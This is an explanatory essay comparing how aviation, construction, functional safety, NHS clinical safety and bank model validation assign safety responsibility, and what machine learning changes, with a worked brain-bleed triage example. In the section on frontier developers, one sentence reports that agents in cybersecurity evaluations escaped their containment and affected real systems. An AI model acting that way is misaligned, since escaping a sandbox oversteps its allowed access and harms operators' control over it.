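# Safety and reliability engineers for machine learning systems, compared with established engineering fields

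## What safety and reliability engineers do, and what machine learning changes

Safety engineers and reliability engineers work on systems that can injure people, such as aircraft, railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. A safety engineer analyses how a system could cause harm, sets requirements that keep the risk down, and builds or checks the case that the system is safe enough to use. A reliability engineer sets, measures and maintains targets for how often the system fails. Both jobs took their modern form after the Second World War, when the first ballistic missiles and nuclear power stations were built. Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from training on data, rather than from rules written by a programmer as in older software. It is now used in some of the systems these engineers work on, and in many organisations that have never employed either kind of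 engineer.

### Safety, reliability, hazard and risk

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is, so both a rare reactor meltdown and a common car crash can count as large risks. No system is free of risk, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes that decision as one for engineers, companies, regulators and the public together. The tolerable level depends on the setting. For example, people accept more risk from an aircraft on military service than from the same aircraft carrying passengers. The report counts injury and damage to property or the environment as harm. The Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Safety* also counts stress, financial loss and damage to society, and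 this wider definition matters for software that only produces text.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm in some circumstances. SEBoK's *System Safety* quotes the US military's safety standard, which describes a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned ..." that injures someone or damages something. A delivery robot is in a hazardous state when it is moving too fast and has not recognised the pedestrians around it, even if it misses them all.

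Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. This definition does not include harm, so a system can be safe or reliable without being both.

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw with 70 people aboard, and two of them died. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the aircraft was serviceable. Its control logic let the spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft) rise only when both main landing-gear legs had compressed under load or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The engines' thrust reversers needed both legs compressed. The pilots came in fast because they had heard warnings of windshear. They also banked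 against a crosswind, so the right leg touched first, and the left leg followed nine seconds and about 750 metres later. Until then the crew had neither spoilers nor reversers, and no way to override the logic. The commission mainly blamed the crew, who could still have abandoned the landing, and named the design as a contributing factor. The logic had worked as its designers specified, so a reliability test would have found nothing wrong with it.

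Railway signalling is the opposite case. Engineers design signalling equipment so that when it breaks, trains stop. A signal that broke down this way every week would be very unreliable, but it would delay passengers rather than injure them. Poor reliability can still create risk indirectly, according to *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), a strategy paper from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road. Staff soon get stopped trains moving again under "degraded working", which depends on people following procedures and communicating well, with few engineering controls to back them up. Equipment also sometimes fails in a way that lets trains continue towards danger. Railway engineers call this a wrong-side failure, and one caused the 1988 accident at Clapham Junction.

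How much safety differs from reliability depends largely on whether the system has a safe state to fall back on. An airliner at cruising height can't safely shut down as a reactor can, so much of its safety depends on its reliability. The same test is useful for software. For example, a hypothetical but ordinary program might read head scans and move suspected brain bleeds to the front of a radiologist's queue. If it crashes, the radiologist reads the scans in order of arrival, as before. If it keeps running but misses a bleed, other patients move ahead of the patient with the bleed, who may wait longer than without the software.

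### The sequence of work

Safety work on an engineered system follows a fairly settled order. The National Academies committee lists eight steps, which the table condenses to six. The last column shows who typically does each step, though the committee does not assign the steps to professions and job titles vary considerably between industries.

| Stage | The work | Who usually leads |
|---|---|---|
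| Hazard analysis | Find the states that could lead to harm, and their causes | Safety engineer, with people who know the setting |
| Risk assessment | Judge how likely and how severe each harm is, and rank the hazards | Safety engineer, using failure data from the reliability engineer |
| Requirements | Choose safeguards; state what each must do and how dependably | Safety engineer for the safeguards, reliability engineer for the numerical targets |
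| Design | Build the system and its safeguards | Designers, with the reliability engineer advising on spare capacity and backups |
| Verification and validation | Check that the system meets its specification, and that the specification meets the real need | A team separate from the designers |
| Operation | Monitor, maintain and change the system | The operator, with both specialists studying the failures |

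Some industries add certification, a formal statement by an authorised body that the product meets set requirements. Hazard analysis comes first because design choices soon become hard to undo. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied accidents in computer-controlled systems for about forty years, cites an estimate that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions affecting safety are made in the earliest phases of a project.

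The two specialists also look for problems in different directions. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, explains why this matters using an accident at an English chemical plant. The programmers of the plant's control computer had been told that if any fault occurred, the program should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. One day, a sensor happened to report low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the flow of cooling water had only begun to rise. The program sounded the alarm and froze the controls, so the flow stayed too low, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air.

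Every component in this accident worked as specified. A reliability engineer typically works up from individual parts, asking how each might fail and what would follow. This method, called failure mode and effects analysis, can easily miss an accident in which nothing fails. A safety engineer works down from a hazardous state, such as "catalyst in, too little cooling", and looks for any combination of events that could produce it, including components behaving correctly. If anyone had found this combination beforehand, the remedy would have been to open the water valve before the catalyst valve, with no need to calculate the probability of an accident.

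Leveson, an advocate of the top-down approach, concludes that "high reliability numbers do not guarantee safety". She acknowledges that commercial aviation relies heavily on reliability targets for components and has one of the best safety records of any industry. She attributes this to airliner designs changing slowly, which lets engineers learn from each accident and apply the lesson to the next design. Few people would say that machine learning systems change slowly.

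### What changes when a component is learned

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data. The National Academies committee's eight findings, numbered 3-1 to 3-8, describe how such components affect the sequence above. The committee wrote mostly about physical systems, such as automated vehicles, hospital robots and the power grid, rather than chatbots, and it described the field as of the end of 2024.

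A tester can check a conventional component against its written specification. But nobody knows how to write down what counts as a car in an image, so a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. That set is always incomplete, and engineers have to assume that the component behaves smoothly between the examples. Under Finding 3-4, designers should therefore specify how much data is needed and along which dimensions it must vary. They can plot accuracy against the quantity of data, choose a target accuracy, and estimate how many examples they need to reach it.

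When developers specify a task by example, the model can fit a pattern that nobody intended. Developers found that one system for telling bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background. Such a system passes any test in which the bears stand in snow. According to Finding 3-6, tests should target these spurious correlations. One way to do this is to alter the backgrounds.

Learned components make significant numbers of errors, partly because sensor data are incomplete and partly because learning is statistical, according to Finding 3-1 of the National Academies report. The best image classifier the report cites correctly labels 97.0 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set. The report compares this with a common baseline for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. A 3 percent error rate is thirty million times higher. The comparison is loose, since a mislabelled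 photograph is not an accident, and aviation's one-in-a-billion figure is a rate of catastrophes per hour of flight. But the committee's conclusion that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap hardly depends on the exact factor. The rest of the system therefore has to keep the learned component's errors from causing accidents.

It can do so partly by acting cautiously when the component is unsure, which is the main point of Finding 3-2. A car whose cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and look again. This works only if the component reports its uncertainty accurately. Under Finding 3-5, the component should therefore be calibrated, meaning that 99 percent of the answers it gives with 99 percent confidence should be correct.

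All these figures hold only for data like the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The committee gives the example of an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural people. Training tends to lower average error by letting the model do worse on rare cases, so the error rate rises where those cases are common, even though the software has not changed. The brain-bleed program could have the same problem at a new hospital.

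Engineers' standard defence here is to state an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and have the system refuse to run outside it. This defence is weaker with learned components, because the detector that checks whether the system is inside its domain is often learned too, and makes errors of its own. The makers of a detector for novel objects also cannot collect examples of what they have not thought of. According to Finding 3-7, the validity of these detectors therefore depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. Finding 3-3 adds that a system in an open world, such as a public road, needs a permanent process for detecting novelties, collecting data on them and retraining.

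The last difference is that machine learning makes it harder to combine failure probabilities. Aircraft engineers trace each hazard to the components involved and limit how often each component may fail, so that the whole aircraft stays within the regulator's limit. When failures are independent, engineers can multiply their probabilities to find the chance that they all happen together. Suppose an obstacle detector misses 3 percent of obstacles. Two independent detectors would both miss 0.09 percent, and six would all miss fewer than one in a billion. That last figure isn't credible, because detectors trained on similar data are likely to miss the same obstacles. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents built on the same model failed together so often that multiplying their separate reliabilities gave the wrong answer.

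Looking inside the model does not make the calculation possible. A large neural network has millions or billions of numerical parameters, and engineers cannot inspect them for gaps in what the network has learned, let alone assign each one a failure rate and add up the rates.

This calculation had problems before machine learning. Leveson argues in Communications of the ACM that most such assessments count only random hardware failures, assume that failures are independent, and leave out software logic and human decisions. She reports that virtually every accident she has examined involved a system whose assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. Her sample consists of accidents, so it cannot show how often the assessments are right. Her findings do suggest that learned components make an old weakness worse, because engineers cannot trace them back to requirements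 as they can a line of conventional code.

The committee concludes in Finding 3-8 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, and that developers must redesign them to hold a verified accuracy throughout their operating domain. This is slightly at odds with the committee's own remark that perception systems built this way will never be perfect. *Safety* instead advises treating every model as an unreliable component and designing the system so that the model's mistakes do no harm. The two aims are compatible, but engineers can act only on the second today.

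Much of this also applies to language models and to agents, which are programs that use such models to take actions. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence. The evidence is no longer valid when the model, its documents or its tools change. They think the older methods still apply once engineers reinterpret some terms, so that a "repair" may be a round of retraining and "exposure" may be measured in software calls instead of hours or miles.

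Making a model more capable does not automatically make it reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of its measures, consistency, shows how agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of repeated attempts, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time at every task scores 0. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first fails predictably, so its users can learn which tasks not to give it. Developers have released stronger models since, so the gap between capability and reliability may have changed.

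### Three kinds of organisation

The National Academies committee was thinking mainly of companies that make safety-critical products, such as cars and medical devices. These companies control the design, know roughly where the product will run, and often already employ safety engineers. They have difficulty fitting a learned component into a process that relies on written specifications.

Organisations that deploy bought-in models, such as hospitals, banks and airlines, know their own setting well but usually have little access to the training data or the model's internals. Pan and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte Australia report for the government that cited nonexistent works. Nobody was physically hurt in either case, and many such organisations have never had a reason to hire a safety engineer.

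Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, have the reverse problem. They know the model but cannot list its uses, so they have no operating domain, in the usual sense, to test against. Some hazards also arise before release. In cybersecurity evaluations, agents have escaped their containment and affected real systems outside the test. All three kinds of organisation could be involved in a single head scan, if a device company built the triage program on a frontier developer's model and sold it to a hospital.

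The National Academies committee calls for a new engineering discipline that draws on machine learning and systems engineering, while *Safety* argues that traditional safety engineering can handle most of the practical concerns. Neither position settles who should do the work. On the first Atlas and Titan missile projects, every designer, manager and engineer was responsible for safety, but nobody had it as a specific job. Leveson recounts that many problems at the interfaces between parts went unnoticed until too late, and that four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service. The missiles were also new and dangerous technology, so this history at most suggests that safety specialists would have helped. It is still unclear whether organisations that build or use machine learning need safety and reliability specialists at all, which parts of the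 work those specialists should do, and whether they should have the authority to stop a release or only to advise on it.

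## How established fields decide who answers for safety

Aviation, construction, medicine and banking all have people who sign off a system before others rely on it, but the signer's authority and personal risk differ by field. The engineer who signs for part of an American airliner often works for the manufacturer while acting for the government. An engineer who signs the drawings for a bridge risks their own licence. A bank's model validator usually has no licence or government role, and has only the authority the bank grants. The fields also differ in who checks the work and whether anyone can block it.

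### Delegated certification in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every airliner design before it enters service in the United States. The manufacturer has to show that the design complies with the regulations, and the FAA has to find that it does. The FAA acknowledges that it lacks the resources to do all this work, and federal law lets it delegate some to qualified private individuals. Its predecessor began appointing them in the 1940s, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005).

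The FAA appoints individual engineers, called designated engineering representatives, to approve technical data in a stated specialty, such as structures or engines. Some work for a manufacturer and others are consultants. Each deals regularly with an FAA contact who oversees their work. The FAA can end an appointment if the representative has not done the job properly or, under the Code of Federal Regulations, "for any reason the Administrator considers appropriate".

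In 2005 the FAA created organisation designation authorisation (ODA), which was fully in place by 2009. Under ODA the FAA delegates to a company, and the company chooses which employees will act for the FAA. The FAA planned to supervise the company's system as a whole, leave well-understood designs to the company, and reserve its own engineers for new or dangerous ones.

ODA changed the reporting line for manufacturers' employees who acted for the FAA. It did not create their conflict of interest, because employees could also act for the FAA under the earlier arrangement. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, states that Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorised representatives. Boeing managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists, partly to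 reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves an aircraft manufacturer as a design organisation on condition that the company independently checks every demonstration of compliance. A designer produces a calculation or test report to show that the aircraft meets a particular rule, and a compliance verification engineer reads it and signs only if it does show that. The verification engineer can't be the person who wrote the document, but can work for the same company, even in the same office. The head of the design organisation then declares that the whole product complies, and a separate group audits whether the checking system is working.

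These European verifiers act only for the company, so they do not have to represent an employer and a regulator at once, although the employer still pays their salary. EASA chooses which demonstrations to examine itself, based on how novel and critical the design is and how well the company has performed before. It accepts the rest on the company's declaration and issues the certificate. Accident rates are very low under both systems, so it is hard to use them to judge which is better.

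### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. In both, a faulty sensor for the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines affected its stability in some conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

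In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA first kept the safety documents for MCAS and later handed them over to Boeing, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes. The panel counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Of these, 24 were engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 Boeing representatives.

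However, the FAA normally delegated much of its certification work. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, and US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. The share of tasks delegated therefore matters less than which tasks the FAA delegated and what it heard about them.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which Boeing's representatives knew something important about MCAS that the FAA did not. In 2013 a representative accepted a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it a new function might have meant more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that the design broke no requirement and made minor adjustments.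 Nobody told the FAA about the concern. Several representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The representatives did not tell the FAA about this either, since no rule required them to.

The committee's staff think the representatives viewed their job too narrowly, checking only whether the design met the regulations. That seems right, but pressure may also have played a part. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. (The report's list of findings makes the stronger claim that they had "experienced" such pressure.) A Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told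 the Seattle Times that the older designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and he thought ODA had removed that check.

Keeping the decisions inside the FAA would not have fully solved the problem. FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour at least twice, over the rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

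Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the regulations, but if it did, the regulations themselves were arguably the bigger problem. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation had concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue. However, the report's account of delegation and staffing comes largely from the Joint Authorities panel and the Transportation Department's inspector general, so it does not depend on the Democratic staff's judgement.

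Congress changed the law in December 2020. Since January 2022, the U.S. Code's *Approval of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members* has required the FAA to approve each new member an aircraft or engine designer selects for its ODA unit, and to decide within 30 days. The FAA also may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about human behavior. The U.S. Code defines such a feature as one whose failure, alone or combined with others, could be catastrophic or hazardous, and exempts routine tasks. MCAS would probably have qualified, because Boeing's hazard assessment had rated a slow pilot response to it as potentially catastrophic.

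Another new section, the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), makes it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, with a civil penalty for violations. It defines interference as blatant behaviour such as harassment or threats, or as giving the person other duties that conflict with the role. A poor pay rise would be hard to fit under either definition. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered in the same law reported that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit in a way that left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking of staff for furlough. Congress added ethics training for unit members later that year.

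US prosecutors charged one person over the MAX. He was a former chief technical pilot at Boeing who had dealt with the FAA about pilot training, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

### Licences and seals in civil engineering

Civil engineers answer for their work more personally. Every US state licenses professional engineers, who typically need an accredited degree and about four years of supervised experience, and must pass two exams. A licensed engineer stamps the final drawings with a personal seal to certify that they did the work or directly supervised it. For most large structures, the local authority will not issue a building permit without that seal. An engineer can therefore delay a project by refusing to seal the drawings, at least until the owner finds another engineer who will.

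Most US states exempt engineers from licensing if they work for a manufacturer on its own products, so most people who design American cars, aircraft and software have never needed a licence. Britain relies more on reputation. Only people on the Engineering Council's register may call themselves chartered engineers, but the law reserves work for them in just a few areas, such as large reservoirs.

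The best-known American case of engineers losing their licences followed the collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri. One walkway crossed the atrium at the fourth floor, and the other hung directly below it at the second. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of the upper walkway and down to the lower one, with a nut under each beam. The nuts under the upper beams held up only the upper walkway, because the rods carried the lower walkway's weight directly to the roof.

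To avoid cutting a screw thread along most of the length of each rod, the steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones. One would hang the upper walkway from the roof, and the other would hang the lower walkway from the upper walkway's beams. This seemingly minor change doubled the load on the connection at the upper beam from *P* to 2*P*, where *P* is the load each walkway puts on each rod.

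On the evening of 17 July 1981, during a crowded dance in the atrium, the rods pulled through the upper beams and both walkways fell. The collapse killed 114 people and injured about 200. The National Bureau of Standards investigated and found that even the original connection would have had only about 60 percent of the strength the city's building code required. Doubling the load reduced this to about 30 percent, and nobody had calculated the strength of either version.

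Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, his project engineer, argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. The fabricator said it had cleared the change with their firm by telephone. The engineers denied this, but their firm had put its review stamp on the fabricator's drawings. Under Missouri law, an engineer who sealed plans was responsible for the whole engineering project unless he expressly disclaimed part of it. An administrative judge found both men grossly negligent in 1985. They and their firm lost their Missouri licences the following year, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges.

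The seal settled who was responsible, but it did not ensure that anyone did the calculation, which two companies had each left to the other. Machine learning projects have similar gaps, for instance when a device company retrains a model it bought from a supplier and each company assumes that the other has tested the result. A named person who answers for the whole system would have a strong reason to ask whether anyone had tested it.

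### Levels of design checking

European structural codes deal with the missing calculation more directly. The main Eurocode, EN 1990, sorts structures by the consequences of failure and suggests a level of checking for each class. For a farm building, where few people would be at risk, the designer can check their own work. For an ordinary block of flats or offices, a different person in the same organisation should check it. For a grandstand or concert hall, a different organisation should do the check. The 2023 revision of the Eurocode keeps these three levels.

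A hotel atrium that holds crowds would plausibly have fallen into the highest class. An outside checker who traced the load path would have had a good chance of noticing the doubled load on the connection, but only if the checker saw the fabricator's drawings as well as the original ones, because the first design did not have that doubled load.

The levels are in an annex that each country can adopt, change or ignore. Germany goes further than most countries by having a state-recognised checking engineer review the structural calculations for larger buildings, usually on behalf of the building authority and for a fee fixed in regulations. A checker who can't win work by charging less or being agreeable has less reason to be lenient with the designer.

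### Duty holders under the Building Safety Act

Professional responsibility did not prevent the Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people in June 2017. Many companies had worked on the refurbishment that covered the tower in combustible cladding, and each could blame another. In response, the Building Safety Act 2022 and its regulations designate duty holders at each stage of a building's life in England.

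During design and construction, the client, the principal designer and the principal contractor each have legal duties to plan and manage the work so that it complies with the building regulations. The client must take reasonable steps to check that the people it appoints are competent. For residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, construction cannot start until the Building Safety Regulator has approved the design, and residents cannot move in until it has issued a completion certificate.

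Once people live in such a building, the duties pass to an accountable person, who owns the common parts or has to repair them. If there are several, the one responsible for the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person, who must register the building, assess the risks of fire and structural failure, and give the regulator a safety case report. A breach that puts people at significant risk of death or serious injury is punishable by up to two years in prison. The accountable person is usually a company, but its directors can also be guilty if they consented to the offence or caused it by neglect.

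Unlike the engineer's seal, the Act places the duty on whoever controls the building and its budget, whether or not they know any engineering. Duty holders have to hire people who do, but they keep the legal duty. The obvious counterpart in machine learning would be the hospital or company that decides to put a model into use.

### Independent assessors in functional safety

Functional safety engineering deals with electronic and software systems that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. Its basic standard is IEC 61508. Engineers give each safety function an integrity level, which the National Academies committee describes as running from 1 (least critical) to 4 (most critical). An assessor then judges whether the work has achieved functional safety and recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection.

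Higher levels require a more independent assessor. At level 1, a person who did not work on the design is enough. Level 2 requires an independent person or department, and level 3 an independent department or organisation. At level 4, the assessor must come from an independent organisation, although a large company can sometimes provide one internally if it has separate management and resources. Where there is a choice, engineers should take the more independent option if the design is complex, the technology is new or they have little experience with similar systems. Most learned components would meet at least one of these conditions.

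The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, grades hazards from A to D. It requires no functional safety assessment at A. At C, the assessor must come from another team and report directly to a different manager. At D, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority over release, but can still work for the same carmaker.

Neither standard is a law in itself, and neither requires the assessor to hold a licence. Regulators and customers often demand compliance, which makes a rejection harder to ignore. If they do not, the assessor's recommendation to reject is only advice to managers, who may still want to ship the product.

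### Clinical safety officers in the English health service

The post closest to the brain-bleed example is the clinical safety officer in the English health service. Two standards on the clinical risks of health software, both first issued in 2009, each require one. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. If a company sold the triage program to an English hospital, the company would need one officer to oversee the hazards in the product, and the hospital would need another to oversee the hazards of using it.

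According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the clinical safety officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in clinical risk management. An engineer without a clinical registration cannot hold the post, however experienced. The requirement for a clinician makes sense for judging how much harm a delayed scan would do, but less sense for judging whether the test data were adequate.

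The clinical safety officer makes sure that the organisation has followed a suitable safety process and signs off the resulting documents, but top management authorises the deployment and accepts the remaining risk. *The Clinical Safety Officer*, by the consultancy Safehand, therefore calls it a common mistake to think that the officer is personally accountable for clinical safety. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 Standards Part 1* (2025) nevertheless describes "a very personal sense of jeopardy" in having to approve the documents as a registered clinician. These statements are compatible because the clinician still answers to a professional regulator for their own conduct, even though management answers for the system.

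The standards have had less legal force than their wording suggests. The current versions, 4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160, date from 2018. Health bodies need only "have regard to" them, which means they must consider them but can depart from them with good reason. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both health bodies and their software suppliers.

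NHS England is reviewing both standards and set 11 September 2026 as the closing date for its consultation, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. Eleven focus groups of manufacturers, care providers and safety officers met between January and July 2025. All of them wanted the requirements to be mandatory and identified gaps, including in the governance of artificial intelligence. They also thought existing enforcement was too weak. Many participants work under these standards or make a living from them, so their complaints about enforcement are more informative than their support for keeping the standards. Thousands of people have trained as clinical safety officers, but NHS England gives no figures on how often one has delayed or stopped a deployment.

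### Model validators in banks

Banks have checked statistical models for longer than most organisations have used machine learning. They use models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses, and a bank can lose a great deal of money on a bad model before anyone notices. In 2011 US regulators issued supervisory guidance, SR 11-7, which made the model validator a standard post in large banks. Validators were generally supposed to have no part in building or using the model, and no stake in whether it passed.

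On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who know enough to criticise a model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. If a validator lacks that standing, the organisation may ignore even an excellent report.

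In other respects the new text is looser. It bases the quality of validation on the rigour of the review, not the reviewers' position in the organisation. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validation is complete, as long as it gives more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as closer monitoring. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. One of the other two agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also withdrew its own handbook on the subject, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

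The guidance covers conventional machine learning, such as a model trained to predict loan defaults. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls for those systems. A bank could therefore have a validator examine its loan-default model but have nobody in a comparable role examine an agent that handles loan applications, even though the agent is probably harder to check.

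Banks have more experience than the other fields in checking models that someone else built, a problem that matters to most organisations using AI. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold the code, data and method, but it still expects the bank to learn what it can about the model's design and performance, validate the model, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes.

### How the posts compare

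The table lists the main posts. Its liability entries omit ordinary employment consequences and negligence claims, which could arise in any post.

| Post | Authority | Independence | Personal liability | Required qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODA unit member, US aviation | Makes compliance findings for the FAA | Usually works for the manufacturer; the law bans interference by supervisors at airliner makers | Loss of the role | FAA approval of each new member |
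| Compliance verification engineer, EU aviation | Signs or refuses to sign compliance documents | Not the document's author; same company | No special liability | Competence that the company must establish |
| Licensed engineer, US construction | Seals drawings or withholds the seal | None required; often the designer | Loss of licence | Degree, experience, examinations and state licence |
| Outside design checker, top Eurocode level | Checks the design before construction | Different organisation | Varies by country | Varies by country |
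| Principal accountable person, England | Manages the safety of an occupied building | None; controls the building | Prosecution, including of company directors | None |
| Functional safety assessor | Recommends acceptance or rejection | Person, department or organisation, depending on risk | No special liability | Competence for the task; no licence |
| Clinical safety officer, England | Approves clinical safety documents | None required; works for the supplier or care provider | Professional registration | Senior registered clinician with risk training |
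| Bank model validator, US | Challenges models and seeks changes | Enough to stay objective | No special liability | Relevant expertise; no licence |

The people who check safety are seldom both personally liable and independent. American engineers who can lose a licence over a drawing often check their own team's work, while functional safety assessors, who may have to come from another organisation, risk little beyond their reputations. This may be because liability and independence partly substitute for each other. A designer who could lose a licence has a reason to be careful, and an outsider has less reason to be lenient.

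The power to refuse approval depends mostly on whether the law requires a signature. An owner who dismisses an engineer for withholding a seal still needs a seal, but a bank manager can ignore a validator's objections to a model unless the bank's own rules prevent it. Most organisations that build or use machine learning are in the bank's position. Outside regulated products such as aircraft and medical devices, few need anyone's signature before release, and their engineers seldom hold a licence that a board could take away. These organisations could introduce independent checking now by putting the checkers under a different manager or hiring another firm, but a sanction like the one that ended Gillum's and Duncan's practice in Missouri would need legislation.

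## Finding the hazards and writing safety requirements

Nobody can responsibly sign for a system without knowing how it could hurt someone. Engineers use hazard analysis to find this out, then write requirements for what the system must do, or must never do, to keep the risk acceptable. Two widely used methods are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works up from the parts, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), Leveson's version of the top-down approach. The choice of method can matter a lot, as the brain-bleed program shows.

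### The brain-bleed program in numbers

Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 head scans a year, of which 1,000 show a bleed. The program catches 95 percent of the bleeds and moves those scans to the front of the queue. The other 50 stay in the slow queue. If 2 percent of those delays cause harm, the program's misses harm one patient a year:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1

These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but the catch rate is realistic. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports an average catch rate of 93.6 percent for 12 bleed detectors, based on their US clearance documents. Three services in routine use for over 15 months caught about 97, 95 and 93 percent, according to the counts in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*. Software at a British company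 that reads scans remotely did worse, missing 16 bleeds, or 14.3 percent, according to *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*.

The 2 percent is more of a guess. The British auditors did not report any of the 16 missed bleeds as significant, which suggests that few such delays do harm. But the delays can be long. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a hospital where the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19 after the software was introduced.

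The calculation leaves out the 950 patients who get help sooner because the program catches their bleeds. The program could easily do more good than harm overall, but a safety engineer still has to ask what happens to the 50 patients whose bleeds it misses.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA team begins by listing everything the system has to do, or every step in a process. For each item, the team writes down how it could go wrong (the failure mode), what effect that would have, what might cause it and how it would be detected. The team then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the difficulty of detection. It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and works on the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

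A short worksheet for the brain-bleed program might look like this, with invented scores:

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program misses a small bleed | Scan waits in the slow queue | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| Program mistakes motion blur for a bleed | Scan without a bleed jumps the queue | 3 | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Server stops | Radiologist reads scans in order of arrival | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |

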